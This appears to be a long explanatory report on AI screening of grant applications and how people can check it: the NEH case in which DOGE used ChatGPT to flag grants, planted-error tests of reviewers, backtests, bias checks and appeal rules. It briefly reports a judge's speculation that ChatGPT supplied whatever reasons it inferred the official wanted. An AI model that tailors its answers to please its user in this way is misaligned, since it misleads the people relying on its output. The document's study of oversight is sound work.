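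The government argued that the right to free speech does not require it to fund every kind of expression. McMahon accepted that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future grants, but not that it could cancel existing grants because of the views they seemed to express, especially when Congress had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures.

The government denied classifying grants by race, religion or other protected characteristics, though Fox had testified that one documentary counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race". The government also said the terminations were a rational way to promote merit and reduce waste. McMahon found no evidence that anyone had compared the grants' merit.

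The government's argument most relevant to AI screening was that ChatGPT, not the officials, had made any classification by viewpoint. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that officials had adopted its answers as their own. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

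McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She declared them without legal effect (Washington Examiner, *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*) and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. NEH has begun restoring the grants (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, 2026). Just after the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal (IBTimes UK, *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*).

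The ruling does not set a legal standard for how much human oversight AI-assisted spending decisions need, although IBTimes UK also suggested that it does. McMahon did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the claim that would have tested the quality of the review. She also said that it did not matter whether DOGE's classifications were coherent, because officials had set out to remove disfavoured ideas. An agency that used a similar tool for a lawful purpose would therefore find nothing in the ruling on how carefully its staff must check the flags.

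### AI error and the officials' aims

The NEH case is weak evidence about how often AI makes mistakes. Almost any model would have given bad answers, because the question left DEI undefined and asked whether a project related to it "at all". McMahon also chose striking examples to make her point, and nobody has checked all of ChatGPT's answers against an agreed definition. She speculated that ChatGPT supplied whatever reasons it inferred Fox wanted, which is plausible but untested in this case.

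One pair of answers does look clearly inconsistent. ChatGPT answered yes to a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and no to a series for veterans in West Texas.

The officials' aims probably mattered more than the errors. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to isolate additional grants to terminate, and McDonald understood the goal to be "a clean slate". About 97% of the grants on the two lists were marked for cancellation. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE terminated because of a supposed link to DEI. Roughly 400 others lost their funding without such a link, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have prevented those terminations.

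Automation bias is therefore a poor explanation for what Fox did. A reviewer with automation bias wants the right answer but relies too heavily on the machine for it. Fox was looking for grants to cancel, and under oath he defended several of the flags as correct. Better explanations from the AI, or more time, would have given him no reason to change his mind.

McDonald's part in the case is more useful to a funder that does want accurate decisions. He could tell just from reading the spreadsheet that some of the explanations made no sense, without knowing that an AI had written them. He objected in writing, but in practice he had no power to stop the terminations.

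### Getting an independent opinion first

A funder can ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar methods with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. The methods reduced overreliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations alone did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the methods that worked best, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

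Recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's can also make people ignore good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI support. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

A funder trying to prevent false rejections can accept wrong overrides, since each one only sends one more weak proposal to full review.

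The method only works if the funder mixes in some unflagged applications, as "la Caixa" did in its pilot. The funder can then ask the reviewer a short question, such as whether the proposal deserves full review, before revealing the flag and letting the reviewer reconsider. A funder that cannot do this for every application could do it for a sample and compare the results.

### Linking each judgement to evidence

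Reviewers can check a specific claim more easily than an overall score. *SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a foundation's criteria for nonprofit grants into 228 small checks, such as whether the budget fits the planned activities. For each check, a language model must cite evidence from the application or mark it as missing. Reviewers can then correct one claim without rewriting the whole assessment.

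Varapaev and colleagues tested SAGE on 35 applications. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two sets of scores agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The kappa between SAGE's overall scores and those from 105 reviews in the original competition was 0.29. The foundation then had reviewers assess the same applications again after reading SAGE's drafts, and the kappa rose to 0.58.

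Those two figures use different units, because the first is for whole applications and the second is for individual criteria. The scores for each criterion allow a fairer comparison. The table leaves out two criteria with fewer than ten assessments in the second round:

| Criterion | Kappa with original reviews | Kappa after reviewers saw SAGE's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Justification of the practice | 0.42 | 0.55 |
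| Logical consistency | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Focus on results | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Budget | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Practical experience | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Organisational capacity | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Agreement rose on every criterion, and it rose most where SAGE and the original reviewers had agreed least. The drafts may have helped reviewers find evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Reviewers may also have moved their scores towards SAGE's, which would be automation bias. Varapaev and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the drafts may have influenced the scores, and suggest a trial that gives randomly chosen reviewers access to them.

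The same problem affects the comparison with a simpler system, which had a kappa of 0.33 in the second round. Reviewers had read SAGE's drafts but not the simpler system's, so SAGE had an advantage unrelated to its accuracy.

The reviewers did not accept everything. The researchers used a language model to match 1,584 claims in SAGE's drafts with the reviewers' comments. The reviewers confirmed 51% of the claims, disputed 19% and did not mention the other 30%. Typical mistakes included faulty arithmetic, evidence taken from the wrong criterion, and too much credit for what an applicant only planned to do.

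An average draft contained about 45 claims, so checking them all would take a long time. The draft also directs attention to what the AI wrote, so a reviewer who verifies every claim could still miss a strength that the AI never mentioned. For an unusual project, that strength may be the reason to fund it.

### Authority and caseload

Reviewers need to be able to override the AI in practice, as the NEH case shows and the UK's draft test of meaningful involvement requires. The simplest rule is that a reviewer's decision to reinstate an application takes effect immediately, without a supervisor's consent. The hotline staff overrode wrong scores even though they needed approval, so good review is still possible under such a requirement, but it gives reviewers a reason to agree with the AI.

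A funder can also require a short reason for confirming a flag as well as for overriding one, so that both take similar effort. The reason should refer to something in the application, because otherwise reviewers can copy the AI's explanation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias.

The evidence on caseload is less clear. The same work reports that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (Rosbach et al., 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon an initially correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

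Even without better evidence, a funder can work out how many flags its reviewers have time to read. If two people each spend half an hour on every flag, 200 flags take 200 hours of reviewer time. Two reviewers who can each spare 40 hours have time for only 80. If there are more flags than that, the funder should lower the cut-off or find more reviewers, since rushing the same two people would undermine the review.

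### Why the override rate is not enough

The override rate, which is the share of flags that reviewers overturn, is easy to calculate but does not show whether reviewers overturned the right flags. Funders often cite it as proof that human review works.

Suppose the screen flags 100 applications, and 20 of those flags are wrong. One reviewer reads carefully, and another picks 20 applications to reinstate at random:

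| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overturned | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong flags caught | 16 | 4 |
| Correct flags overturned | 4 | 16 |
| False rejections left | 4 | 16 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 20%, but the random reviewer leaves four times as many false rejections uncorrected. Similarly, the 38% reinstatement rate at "la Caixa" doesn't show whether reviewers reinstated the right applications.

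The overturn rate also depends on how accurate the screen is. If a new version makes fewer mistakes, careful reviewers should overturn fewer flags. An auditor who sees the rate fall from 20% to 8% can't tell from that alone whether the screen improved or the reviewers stopped paying attention.

A low override rate can be reasonable. NEH's chairs normally accept more than 90% of their advisory council's recommendations on applications, because several groups of experts have already assessed them. But a rate of zero over hundreds of flags is a warning sign, especially if some of the flags are as odd as those in the NEH case.

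### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To find out how many wrong flags reviewers accept, a funder can plant some that it knows are wrong. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

For a grant competition, the test could work like this:

1. Staff choose old applications that won funding and that all their original reviewers rated highly. The current reviewers should not have seen them before.
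2. Staff give each one a false flag in the screen's usual format, with a plausible reason for rejection.
3. They mix these applications with the real flagged ones. Reviewers know that the funder runs tests, but not which files are planted.
4. Staff count how many planted applications the reviewers reinstate, then remove them from the competition.

Suppose the funder plants 30 wrong flags and the reviewers catch all of them. Their true miss rate could still be about 10%. Reviewers who miss 10% of wrong flags in the long run would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30). With a true miss rate of 5%, they would catch all 30 about 21% of the time.

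The usual upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time. If *p* is the miss rate and *n* is the number of planted errors, the probability of a perfect result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 with *n* = 30 gives *p* = 9.5%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives a quick approximation, in this case 10%.

| Planted errors | Missed | Miss rate in the test | True miss rate could be as high as |
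|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 3% | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 24% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |

Whether 10% is good enough depends on how many false rejections reach the reviewers. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the screen flagged nine of the reviewers' top 100. A miss rate of 10% would leave about one of those nine rejected, while 24% would leave about two.

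The limits in the table apply to the reviewers as a group. If ten people each read three of the 30 planted files, one of them could be careless without affecting the total much. A reviewer who catches all three could still have a true miss rate of up to 63%, so the funder would have to combine results from several rounds before judging any one reviewer.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers will easily notice when a famous laboratory's polished proposal has been wrongly flagged. The winning project that the "la Caixa" reviewers missed was unusual, so a good test would include unusual past winners.

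Planting too many errors can make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading proposals is a different task from searching images, but a funder would still be wise to keep planted files to a small share of the total and spread them over the whole review period.

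Finally, a reviewer could pass the test by reinstating every application, so the funder should compare how often reviewers reinstate planted applications and real ones. Reviewers who reinstate all 30 planted applications but only 40 of 200 real ones are telling the two groups apart. If they also reinstate 190 of the 200 real ones, their perfect score on the planted applications means very little, and the screen is saving almost no work.

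## Checking outputs against past decisions

Unlike planted errors, which test the people who check the AI, consistency checks test the AI itself. They can cover every application, including those that pass the screen.

### Running the same application again

In the easiest check, which needs no past decisions, staff run each application through the screen several times, rewording the instructions each time without changing what they ask for. This shows how much a language model's answers vary at random and whether the result depends on one employee's choice of words. Repeating identical instructions is a weaker test because it shows only the random variation.

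A discrepancy is a change in the recommendation. A score that moves from 4.9 to 4.7 makes no difference if the application stays above the cut-off, but many applications are close to it. Suppose a funder flags the lowest 200 of 1,000 applications, and the scores from two wordings follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. About 50 of the 200 flagged applications would lose their flags under the second wording, and 50 others would be flagged instead. Even at a correlation of 0.98, about 22 flags would move to other applications.

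The funder can flag only the applications that fall below the cut-off under every wording of the instructions and send the others to full review, without having to work out which wording was right. The "la Caixa" Foundation follows a similar rule with its three models. If a large share of the flags changes from one wording to another, the official in charge of the screen should fix the instructions before using any of the results.

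An average can hide this instability. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) sent each application to each model five times with the same instructions and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces random variation, but an application that scores 1, 1, 4 and 4 has the same average as one that scores 2.5 every time, so staff should keep the separate scores.

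A supplier may also update its model during a competition. Staff can detect this by rerunning a fixed set of old applications every week and checking whether the outputs change.

### How to run a backtest

In a backtest, staff run the AI screen on old applications whose outcomes they already know:

1. They choose the instructions and the cut-off using some old rounds, and keep other rounds aside for the test.
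2. They remove anything from the test files that reveals the result, such as reviewers' comments.
3. They run the screen on the test files and list every past winner that it flags.
4. Specialists who were not on the original panel read those winners, mixed with other old applications, and say which deserve full review.

The most important discrepancy is a past winner that the AI flags. The AI may also rate an old rejection highly, but in a live competition the screen would only have sent that application on to reviewers. If the specialists want full review for most of the flagged winners, the funder should lower the cut-off or drop the screen.

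Sandström and Thelwall followed the first step well by refining their instructions on UK applications before testing them on Swedish ones. They also considered whether the models might have already learned who had won, because researchers often name their funders in papers and CVs that end up in training data. They thought this unlikely because language models rarely retain such details about individual academic documents. A funder can reduce the risk by testing on applications submitted after the model's training ended.

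### Stanford Impact Labs

Stanford Impact Labs, a university programme that funds research on social problems, receives more than 70 letters of interest a year. Generalist reviewers shortlist about 15, and subject specialists assess those in more depth. The programme built a system of several AI agents to see whether it could do the generalists' job.

The agents first wrote background analyses of each proposal, including literature reviews. A final agent then compared proposals two at a time and chose the stronger one, in more than a thousand matchups. Software turned the results into a ranking with the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players. Evaluating the whole pool took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

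In a backtest on more than 200 applications from four years, the AI was as good as the generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals that eventually won funding. The comparison favored the reviewers, because a proposal they left off the shortlist could not win.

The AI would have shortlisted some different proposals. The backtest can't show whether those choices were any good, because nobody knows how the proposals would have done in the later rounds. Stanford Impact Labs says that the differences might affect certain fields or methods more than others, and that it is hard to tell bias from better judgement.

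The number of winners also limits what a test of this size can show. If 20 of the old applications had won and the AI had shortlisted all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Stanford Impact Labs has promised a full report, and the most useful figure would be the number of winners the AI left out. In the meantime, the organization is keeping human review of all proposals.

### The Swedish fellowships of 1994

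Sandström and Thelwall used 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council, which they could obtain because Sweden gives the public access to official documents. They scanned the paper files, corrected the text by hand and had a language model translate the Swedish ones. They told the models several times that the year was 1994, so that the models would not mark the proposals down as out of date.

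Six models scored each proposal from 0 to 4 on the research question, the method and the applicant's competence. Their overall scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.22 on average. The highest correlation was 0.33, from Gemma 3 27B when it saw only titles and summaries. Part of its lead is probably luck, because this was the best of eleven combinations of model and text. With 142 applications, the margin of error around that result runs from roughly 0.18 to 0.47, so a funder testing a single round of this size could not tell a poor screen from a fairly good one.

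The models did about as well without the main text of the proposal as with it. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses" and not evaluations in any meaningful sense. A screen like this may identify topics that reviewers tend to like, but it is unlikely to detect a missing control group in an experiment.

Twenty-six proposals had scores from two panels, and these scores had a correlation of 0.62. Each Swedish panel's score was an average of five people's, whereas the UK correlation of 0.24 was between individual reviewers. By the reliability formula, averages of five UK reviewers would have a correlation of 0.61. The Swedish experts therefore seem to have agreed with each other about as much as the UK experts did, although 26 proposals is a small sample.

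### UKRI's planned trial

UKRI plans a much larger test with the UK Metascience Unit, which runs experiments on research funding. They will compare the conclusions AI would have reached about past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI's announcement of the trial gives no results and no date for them.

Yusuf and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their study of 2,267 UKRI applications, with modest results. The Open University project on four possible roles for AI also uses funded and unfunded UKRI applications. According to the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, the researchers will simulate real panels and measure the effects on the consistency of decisions, processing time and reviewers' workload. They aimed to give funders a blueprint by October 2026.

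Other funders would benefit most from knowing how many past winners the AI would have flagged at each cut-off in each field. UKRI says it will monitor how its changes affect equality and diversity, so it should also have reason to publish the results by group.

### What a noisy record can show

An average of three UK reviewers' scores has a reliability of only 0.49, so even a perfect judge of merit's scores would correlate with it at about 0.7. In a backtest, some of that judge's correct answers would therefore look like mistakes.

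Suppose reviewers scored 1,000 applications and the top 200 won. If all scores follow bell curves, a backtest would give these results:

| | Correlation with the record | Winners in its own top 200 | Winners in its lowest 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0.70 | 113 | 2 |
| Screen about as good as Gemma | 0.26 | 62 | 22 |
| Random choice | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A perfect judge would disagree with the reviewers about 87 of the 200 winners, so a long list of disagreements near the funding line is weak evidence against a screen. But a perfect judge would put only about two winners in the lowest fifth. If a screen puts 22 there, noise in the past decisions can't explain most of them, so the screen is making real mistakes. Counting the winners a screen puts in the lowest fifth is therefore a much better test than the overall correlation.

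The record of past decisions can also get noisier. When NSF cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two, it lowered the reliability of the average review score from 0.49 to 0.39, assuming that its reviewers agree about as well as the UK ones. A perfect judge's scores would then have a correlation of about 0.62 with the average scores of proposals that had only two reviews. A funder comparing backtests from before and after the change might wrongly think that its screen had got worse.

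Sandström and Thelwall suggest using AI scores to check past decisions, by looking for applications that happened to get several harsh reviewers. This is a reasonable way to choose applications for another look, but with a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, most of the gaps between the AI and the reviewers would be the AI's errors.

### Missing outcomes and changing criteria

A funder can see what its grant winners published, but it usually does not know what the rejected projects would have achieved. Staff could follow the projects of rejected applicants who find money elsewhere, but these applicants are not typical, because another funder thought they were worth supporting. The record also becomes less complete once the screen is in use, because applications it rejects no longer get full reviews unless the funder orders them for a random sample.

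Past decisions may also reflect rules that have since changed. UKRI is testing AI on past applications and also trying out a weighted scoring system that balances excellence against the aims of each funding call. A model that matched the 2023 decisions perfectly could be wrong under the new weights. Before a backtest, staff should list what has changed since that round and leave out any decisions that depended on a criterion the funder has dropped.

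The instructions behind past decisions are sometimes unavailable. Sandström and Thelwall did not have the ones given to the Swedish reviewers, so they had to write the models' instructions from the descriptions of the scoring scale. Some of the disagreement they found between the models and the experts may come from differences between the two sets of instructions.

### Comparing a new case with similar ones

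A funder can also check individual results during a live competition. Software converts each application into a list of numbers that represents its content, then finds the past applications with the closest numbers. The funder might count it as a discrepancy if the AI flags an application but most of its five closest matches went to the panel. A program officer then reads the new application next to the old ones and looks for a difference that explains the result, such as a missing budget. If the officer finds none, the application goes to full review.

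Outputs can also be compared with other cases in the same round. This might have caught ChatGPT's inconsistent answers about the two veterans' discussion series in the humanities case.

This check works best when similar facts should lead to the same result, as with eligibility rules. It is less useful for judging merit, because the software mostly finds proposals on the same subject. Two proposals for a malaria vaccine may use almost the same vocabulary while one has a sound trial design and the other has none. A very unusual project has no close matches, so the check is little help with the applications most at risk of being wrongly rejected.

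Checking outputs against past decisions can also create a lot of work. Suppose a screen produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. The check catches 40% of the wrong ones, which is 20, and misses the other 30. It also flags 15% of the 950 right ones, or about 143. Staff then have about 163 flagged outputs to review, of which only 20, or 12%, are wrong.

The funder can make the check stricter or looser, with results that might look like this:

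| Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs queried | Total queries | Real errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 39 | 10 (26%) |
| 40% | 15% | 163 | 20 (12%) |
| 70% | 40% | 415 | 35 (8%) |

At half an hour each, 163 queries take about 81 hours, or four hours for each real error. This is still better than checking 163 outputs at random, which would turn up only about eight errors. But staff also have to recognise the errors put in front of them, and if they miss 30%, they will correct 14 and leave 36 of the original 50.

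A more accurate screen makes the check less efficient. With ten wrong outputs instead of 50, the same settings would produce about 153 queries, only four of which would involve real errors. Staff who find an error in one query out of 38 will probably start to approve the rest without much thought.

### Comparing outcomes across groups

If a screen slightly marks down applicants from small universities, each rejection may still look reasonable on its own. To detect this bias, staff compare the shares of applications flagged, reinstated and funded across groups, for example by sex, career stage, field or type of institution. They need to keep these details separately if the screen doesn't receive them.

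A discrepancy is a gap too large to attribute to chance. A program officer can't resolve it by reading one application, so it should go to a statistician and to someone with the authority to suspend the screen. They have to find out whether the screen, the reviewers or differences in the applications caused the gap.

Small gaps between groups take a long time to confirm. In 2026, screening at "la Caixa" removed 11% of proposals led by women and 9% of those led by men. If those were the true long-run rates, the foundation would need about 3,500 proposals from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It gets roughly 400 from each group per round, so collecting that many would take about nine years.

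Larger gaps can be detected much sooner. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, examined the same Swedish fellowship competition that Sandström and Thelwall later used, in which 114 people applied for 20 fellowships. Sixteen of the 62 men won (26%), compared with four of the 52 women (8%). A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

Wennerås and Wold then tested whether the women had weaker publication records. They gave each paper points equal to its journal's impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite the journal), so a paper in a journal with a factor of 20 earned 20 points. Among applicants with equal totals, men still got higher scores for competence. A woman needed 64 more points than a man to get the same competence score, while the average applicant had 40 points in total. She therefore had to be about two and a half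 times as productive as the average man.

Knowing a committee member helped about as much as being male, even though members could not score applicants they were connected with. The other members seem to have given those applicants higher scores.

If a funder had backtested screening models against these decisions, a model that copied the bias would have matched them better than a fair one. Funders should therefore compare past decisions across applicant groups before running any backtest.

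### The dispute over the Swedish finding

The finding is still in dispute. Sandström reports in *Do women academics need to work 2.4 times harder to succeed?* that he could reproduce the original calculations, but that the effect largely disappeared once he allowed for differences between committees and fields. Researchers in some fields publish less often or in national journals, so the same number of points can mean different things. He went further in an earlier description of his data in *Reproducibility* (Sandström, 2024), where he claimed that the original dataset contained errors and that men were at a disadvantage after adjustment.

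Hensvik and Nilsson (2025), in *Equality for Granted*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same funder. They describe a substantial bias in favour of men, which disappeared on average after the 1997 disclosure. They also followed applicants for up to 18 years and found that, after the disclosure, winners' long-term research output rose by 27% of a standard deviation in committees that had shown an average level of bias, compared with committees that had been unbiased.

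The evidence on later output makes it more likely that the bias was real. If women had scored lower only because their applications were weaker, giving them more of the grants should not have improved the results. The size of the bias in 1994 is much less certain, because the estimate is based on 114 people spread over 11 committees.

Analysts at a funder would face the same difficulty with an AI screen, because the gap they find can depend on which other differences they adjust for. They should choose the adjustments before looking at the results. Otherwise, a funder that wants to keep its screen can adjust for more and more factors until the gap disappears.

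*Post Hoc Intervention as a Remedy for Gender Bias* (Bergman and Jönsson, 2025) reports that gender bias remained in some panels at the Swedish Research Council, the medical council's successor, after controlling for other factors. It proposes a statistical correction to the scores, ideally early in the process, when more detailed data are available. This correction would be easy to apply to an AI screen, but it is fair only if bias causes the gender gap in scores.

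The Swedish Research Council also supplements its statistics with observers, who attended 14 review panels in 2023, according to its report *Is the assessment of applications gender equal?* (2024). Earlier observations had led panel members to rely less on informal information, such as opinions about an applicant that were not in the application. Observers can't watch an AI system assess applications in this way, but staff can change an applicant's name or university in a copy of the application and see whether the score changes.

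### When a screen is consistently wrong

A screen can pass a rerun check and still be useless, because software that applies fixed rules gives the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. Michigan's fraud detection software for unemployment benefits, for which Ho and colleagues cite a 93% error rate, could have accused the same innocent people on every run.

Using a different model as a check is only a partial solution. In the Swedish test, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other but only 0.22 with the experts'. Some of the models' agreement probably reflects something other than merit as experts see it. If two models flag the same application, a reviewer should give this less weight than two independent opinions.

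### Quality review of veterans' appeals

Finding errors is also not enough if nobody corrects them. The best evidence on whether internal checks reduce later reversals comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals from veterans refused disability payments or other benefits. The Board handles tens of thousands of cases a year and checks a random sample of them, though these cases involve neither grants nor AI.

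Ho, who also led the work on benefits and due process, studied these checks with three colleagues, including a former chief of the Board's quality review office. For nearly 15 years, the office randomly selected 5–10% of judges' draft decisions. Staff attorneys read them and wrote to the judge about any legal error, so the judge could correct it before issuing the decision. Because selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike apart from the review.

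*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions using data on nearly 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the decisions failed on appeal.

The comparison could miss a benefit if judges wrote all their decisions more carefully because any draft might be checked, since the unreviewed cases would have improved too. But the way the Board counted errors suggests a simpler explanation.

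The Board used the reviews to calculate an accuracy rate and reported it to Congress, so each error the attorneys recorded made the Board look worse. The published rate was between 91% and 95% for over a decade, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had found error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

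This does not mean three-quarters of all the Board's decisions were wrong, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal and probably choose the weakest. The court also often sends a case back because the Board explained its decision badly, which doesn't mean the veteran should have won. Still, the reviewers clearly defined error much more narrowly than the court did.

*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor for Congress, shows how narrow the check was. Attorneys looked only for "undebatable" errors and could write to the judge only if a majority of them and their chief agreed. The judge could ignore the letter, and the Board didn't track whether mistakes were corrected. In 2022, the attorneys found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled under the Board's newer appeals system, so correcting every one would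 have changed only about 8% of the reviewed decisions.

A funder could easily make the same mistake. If the team that checks an AI screen also produces the accuracy figure for the annual report, it has a reason to count only obvious errors, such as a misread deadline, and to leave out doubtful judgements of merit. The funder should have someone else calculate the figure. It should also record what happened to the application after each query.

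The Board has since fixed part of the problem. The update to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reports that judges now have ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and that the Board calculates the share who agree, which officials say is high. That share doesn't show whether fewer decisions now fail on appeal. To find out, the Board would have to compare reviewed and unreviewed cases again.

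GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) criticised the Board for not studying whether its judges decide similar cases alike, and more than twenty years later the Board still refuses to do so. The Board argues that judges must be independent and that some variation is proper. GAO replies that measuring differences would not force judges to agree. Grant reviewers could make a similar argument about their own independence, but a funder has no such reason not to measure an AI screen's inconsistencies.

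## Appeals by rejected applicants

Reviewers and consistency checks work with information the funder already has. An appeal adds what the applicant knows, such as where in a 40-page proposal to find the safety plan that the AI reported as missing. An appeal helps only if the applicant learns enough about the rejection to spot the error, the funder's rules allow that kind of complaint, and there is still money to award.

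### Knowing that AI was involved

Early in 2026, NSF returned some applications to its Graduate Research Fellowship Program without review. Eos' *Graduate Students' NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being Returned Without Review* reports that NSF's emails to applicants said only that their research was ineligible and that they had to choose an eligible field. One applicant complained that they had picked their field from NSF's own drop-down menu. Some applicants appealed, and NSF replied that it had "thoroughly screened" their applications and would not consider them further. Grant Witness, a project that tracks changes to US research funding, knew of at least 65 returned applications between January and April, according to Scientific American.

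Some applicants suspected that software had searched for banned words. One had used "underrepresented" in a personal statement, and another worried about "black" in a project on bears. NSF, however, says in its *Additional FAQ* that several program officers with expertise in the field screened every application returned for ineligible research, and that they checked the research plan but not the personal statement. It does not say there whether software picked out any of the applications first. In its December 2025 memo, NSF had encouraged program officers to use automated tools to find proposals to return, so the applicants' question was reasonable. But there is no public evidence that NSF used AI or a keyword list on these fellowships.

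An applicant who doesn't know how the funder reached its decision has to guess what to argue in her appeal. If an official misjudged her topic, the applicant should explain why her research is eligible. If software misread the text and nobody checked, she should ask for a person to read it. A warning in the call that the funder "may" use AI, like the one CRANE gave, doesn't help her choose. The funder would have to tell her in the rejection letter whether AI flagged her application and whether anyone read it afterwards.

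### Reasons an applicant can check

NSF gives much fuller reasons when it declines an ordinary proposal after review. Under *Chapter IV* of its proposal guide, which covers rejections, NSF sends the lead researcher word-for-word copies of the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, any panel summary, an explanation of the decision and a description of how it reviewed the proposal. That description would be a natural place to disclose an AI screen, although the rules don't mention one.

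An applicant who receives full reviews can check them for factual mistakes. If a reviewer wrote that an experiment had no control group, the applicant can point to the page that describes one. But future applicants may have fewer outside opinions to examine. NSF has cut the minimum number of reviews to two and now lets its own staff write reviews, according to its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025). Even fellowship applicants whose applications were reviewed in 2026 got no written comments, only a rank band and ratings on two criteria.

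A language model can write detailed reasons for every rejection at almost no cost, but those reasons may not reflect what produced the score. MIT Solve's staff found faulty reasons in about half of the rejections they agreed with.

Applicants would often get more use from plain facts about the process:

- the score and the cut-off
- which sections of the application the software read
- what the human reviewer did, and when.

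In the UK study by Yusuf and colleagues, for example, the models read only two sections of each application. If a funder screened applications this way, an applicant whose main strength was her team could show that the software hadn't read the section about it. She wouldn't need an expert to confirm this, and the funder couldn't dismiss it as a difference of opinion.

### Procedure or merit

Funders disagree about whether applicants can appeal the judgement of merit. Under NIH's *Appeals of Initial Scientific Review*, applicants can appeal only over flaws in the review process, on four grounds: evidence that a reviewer was biased, a reviewer's conflict of interest, a lack of appropriate expertise in the review group, and factual errors by reviewers that could have substantially changed the outcome. NIH rejects appeals based only on differences of scientific opinion. It also doesn't accept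 appeals about applications made in response to a request for applications, a type of call on a specific topic.

An applicant who appeals has to prove her case. In NIH's *Appeals July 2011* (2011), Sally Amero, then the agency's review policy officer, said that applicants frequently complained about reviewers' expertise but had to show why it was inappropriate. It isn't enough to show that nobody on the panel works on the same topic, because NIH sometimes deliberately chooses reviewers with a broad view of a field.

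Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, is at least as strict. Article 30 of its governing regulation lets applicants challenge only the procedural aspects of an evaluation and expressly excludes the merits. UKRI's research councils have traditionally applied a similar rule.

NSF goes further by letting applicants ask it to reconsider whether a review was "fair and reasonable, both substantively and procedurally". The official in charge may examine the scientific merits and obtain new reviews.

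None of these appeal rules was written with an AI screen in mind. Applying their wording to some possible errors gives mixed results:

| What went wrong | NIH | NSF | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software miscounted the pages | No appeal | No reconsideration | Probably open to review |
| AI rejected a proposal on merit and no expert read it | No appeal | Open if NSF declined the proposal, unclear if it returned it | Open if the rules promised expert evaluation |
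| A reviewer repeated a false statement from an AI summary | Open if it could have changed the outcome | Open | Unclear |
| A low AI score influenced reviewers, with no factual error | No appeal | Open | Probably not open |

NIH accepts an appeal only after it has issued a summary statement, the document with the reviewers' critiques. If NIH used AI to reject applications before review, those applicants would receive no summary statement and so could not appeal under the current rules. The four grounds for appeal also refer to reviewers or the review group, so an applicant would struggle to use them against a decision made by software.

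NIH bans reviewers from using generative AI, but a breach of the ban isn't one of the four grounds for appeal, so the applicant would still have to show that it led to bias or a significant factual error. NSF has gone slightly further by amending its definition of research misconduct to expressly cover fabrication with AI tools when reviewing proposals. An applicant could report a reviewer for citing an invented study, but a misconduct case is about the reviewer's behaviour and wouldn't by itself get the proposal reconsidered.

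### What NSF excludes

NSF allows reconsideration on broad grounds, but not for proposals returned for missing a deadline, leaving too little time before the project starts, or breaking its rules on page limits and format. These are the checks best suited to software, so the broad grounds are less useful against AI screening. If a program misread a font size, the applicant could easily prove the mistake but would have no right to formal reconsideration, though she could still ask the program officer to correct it.

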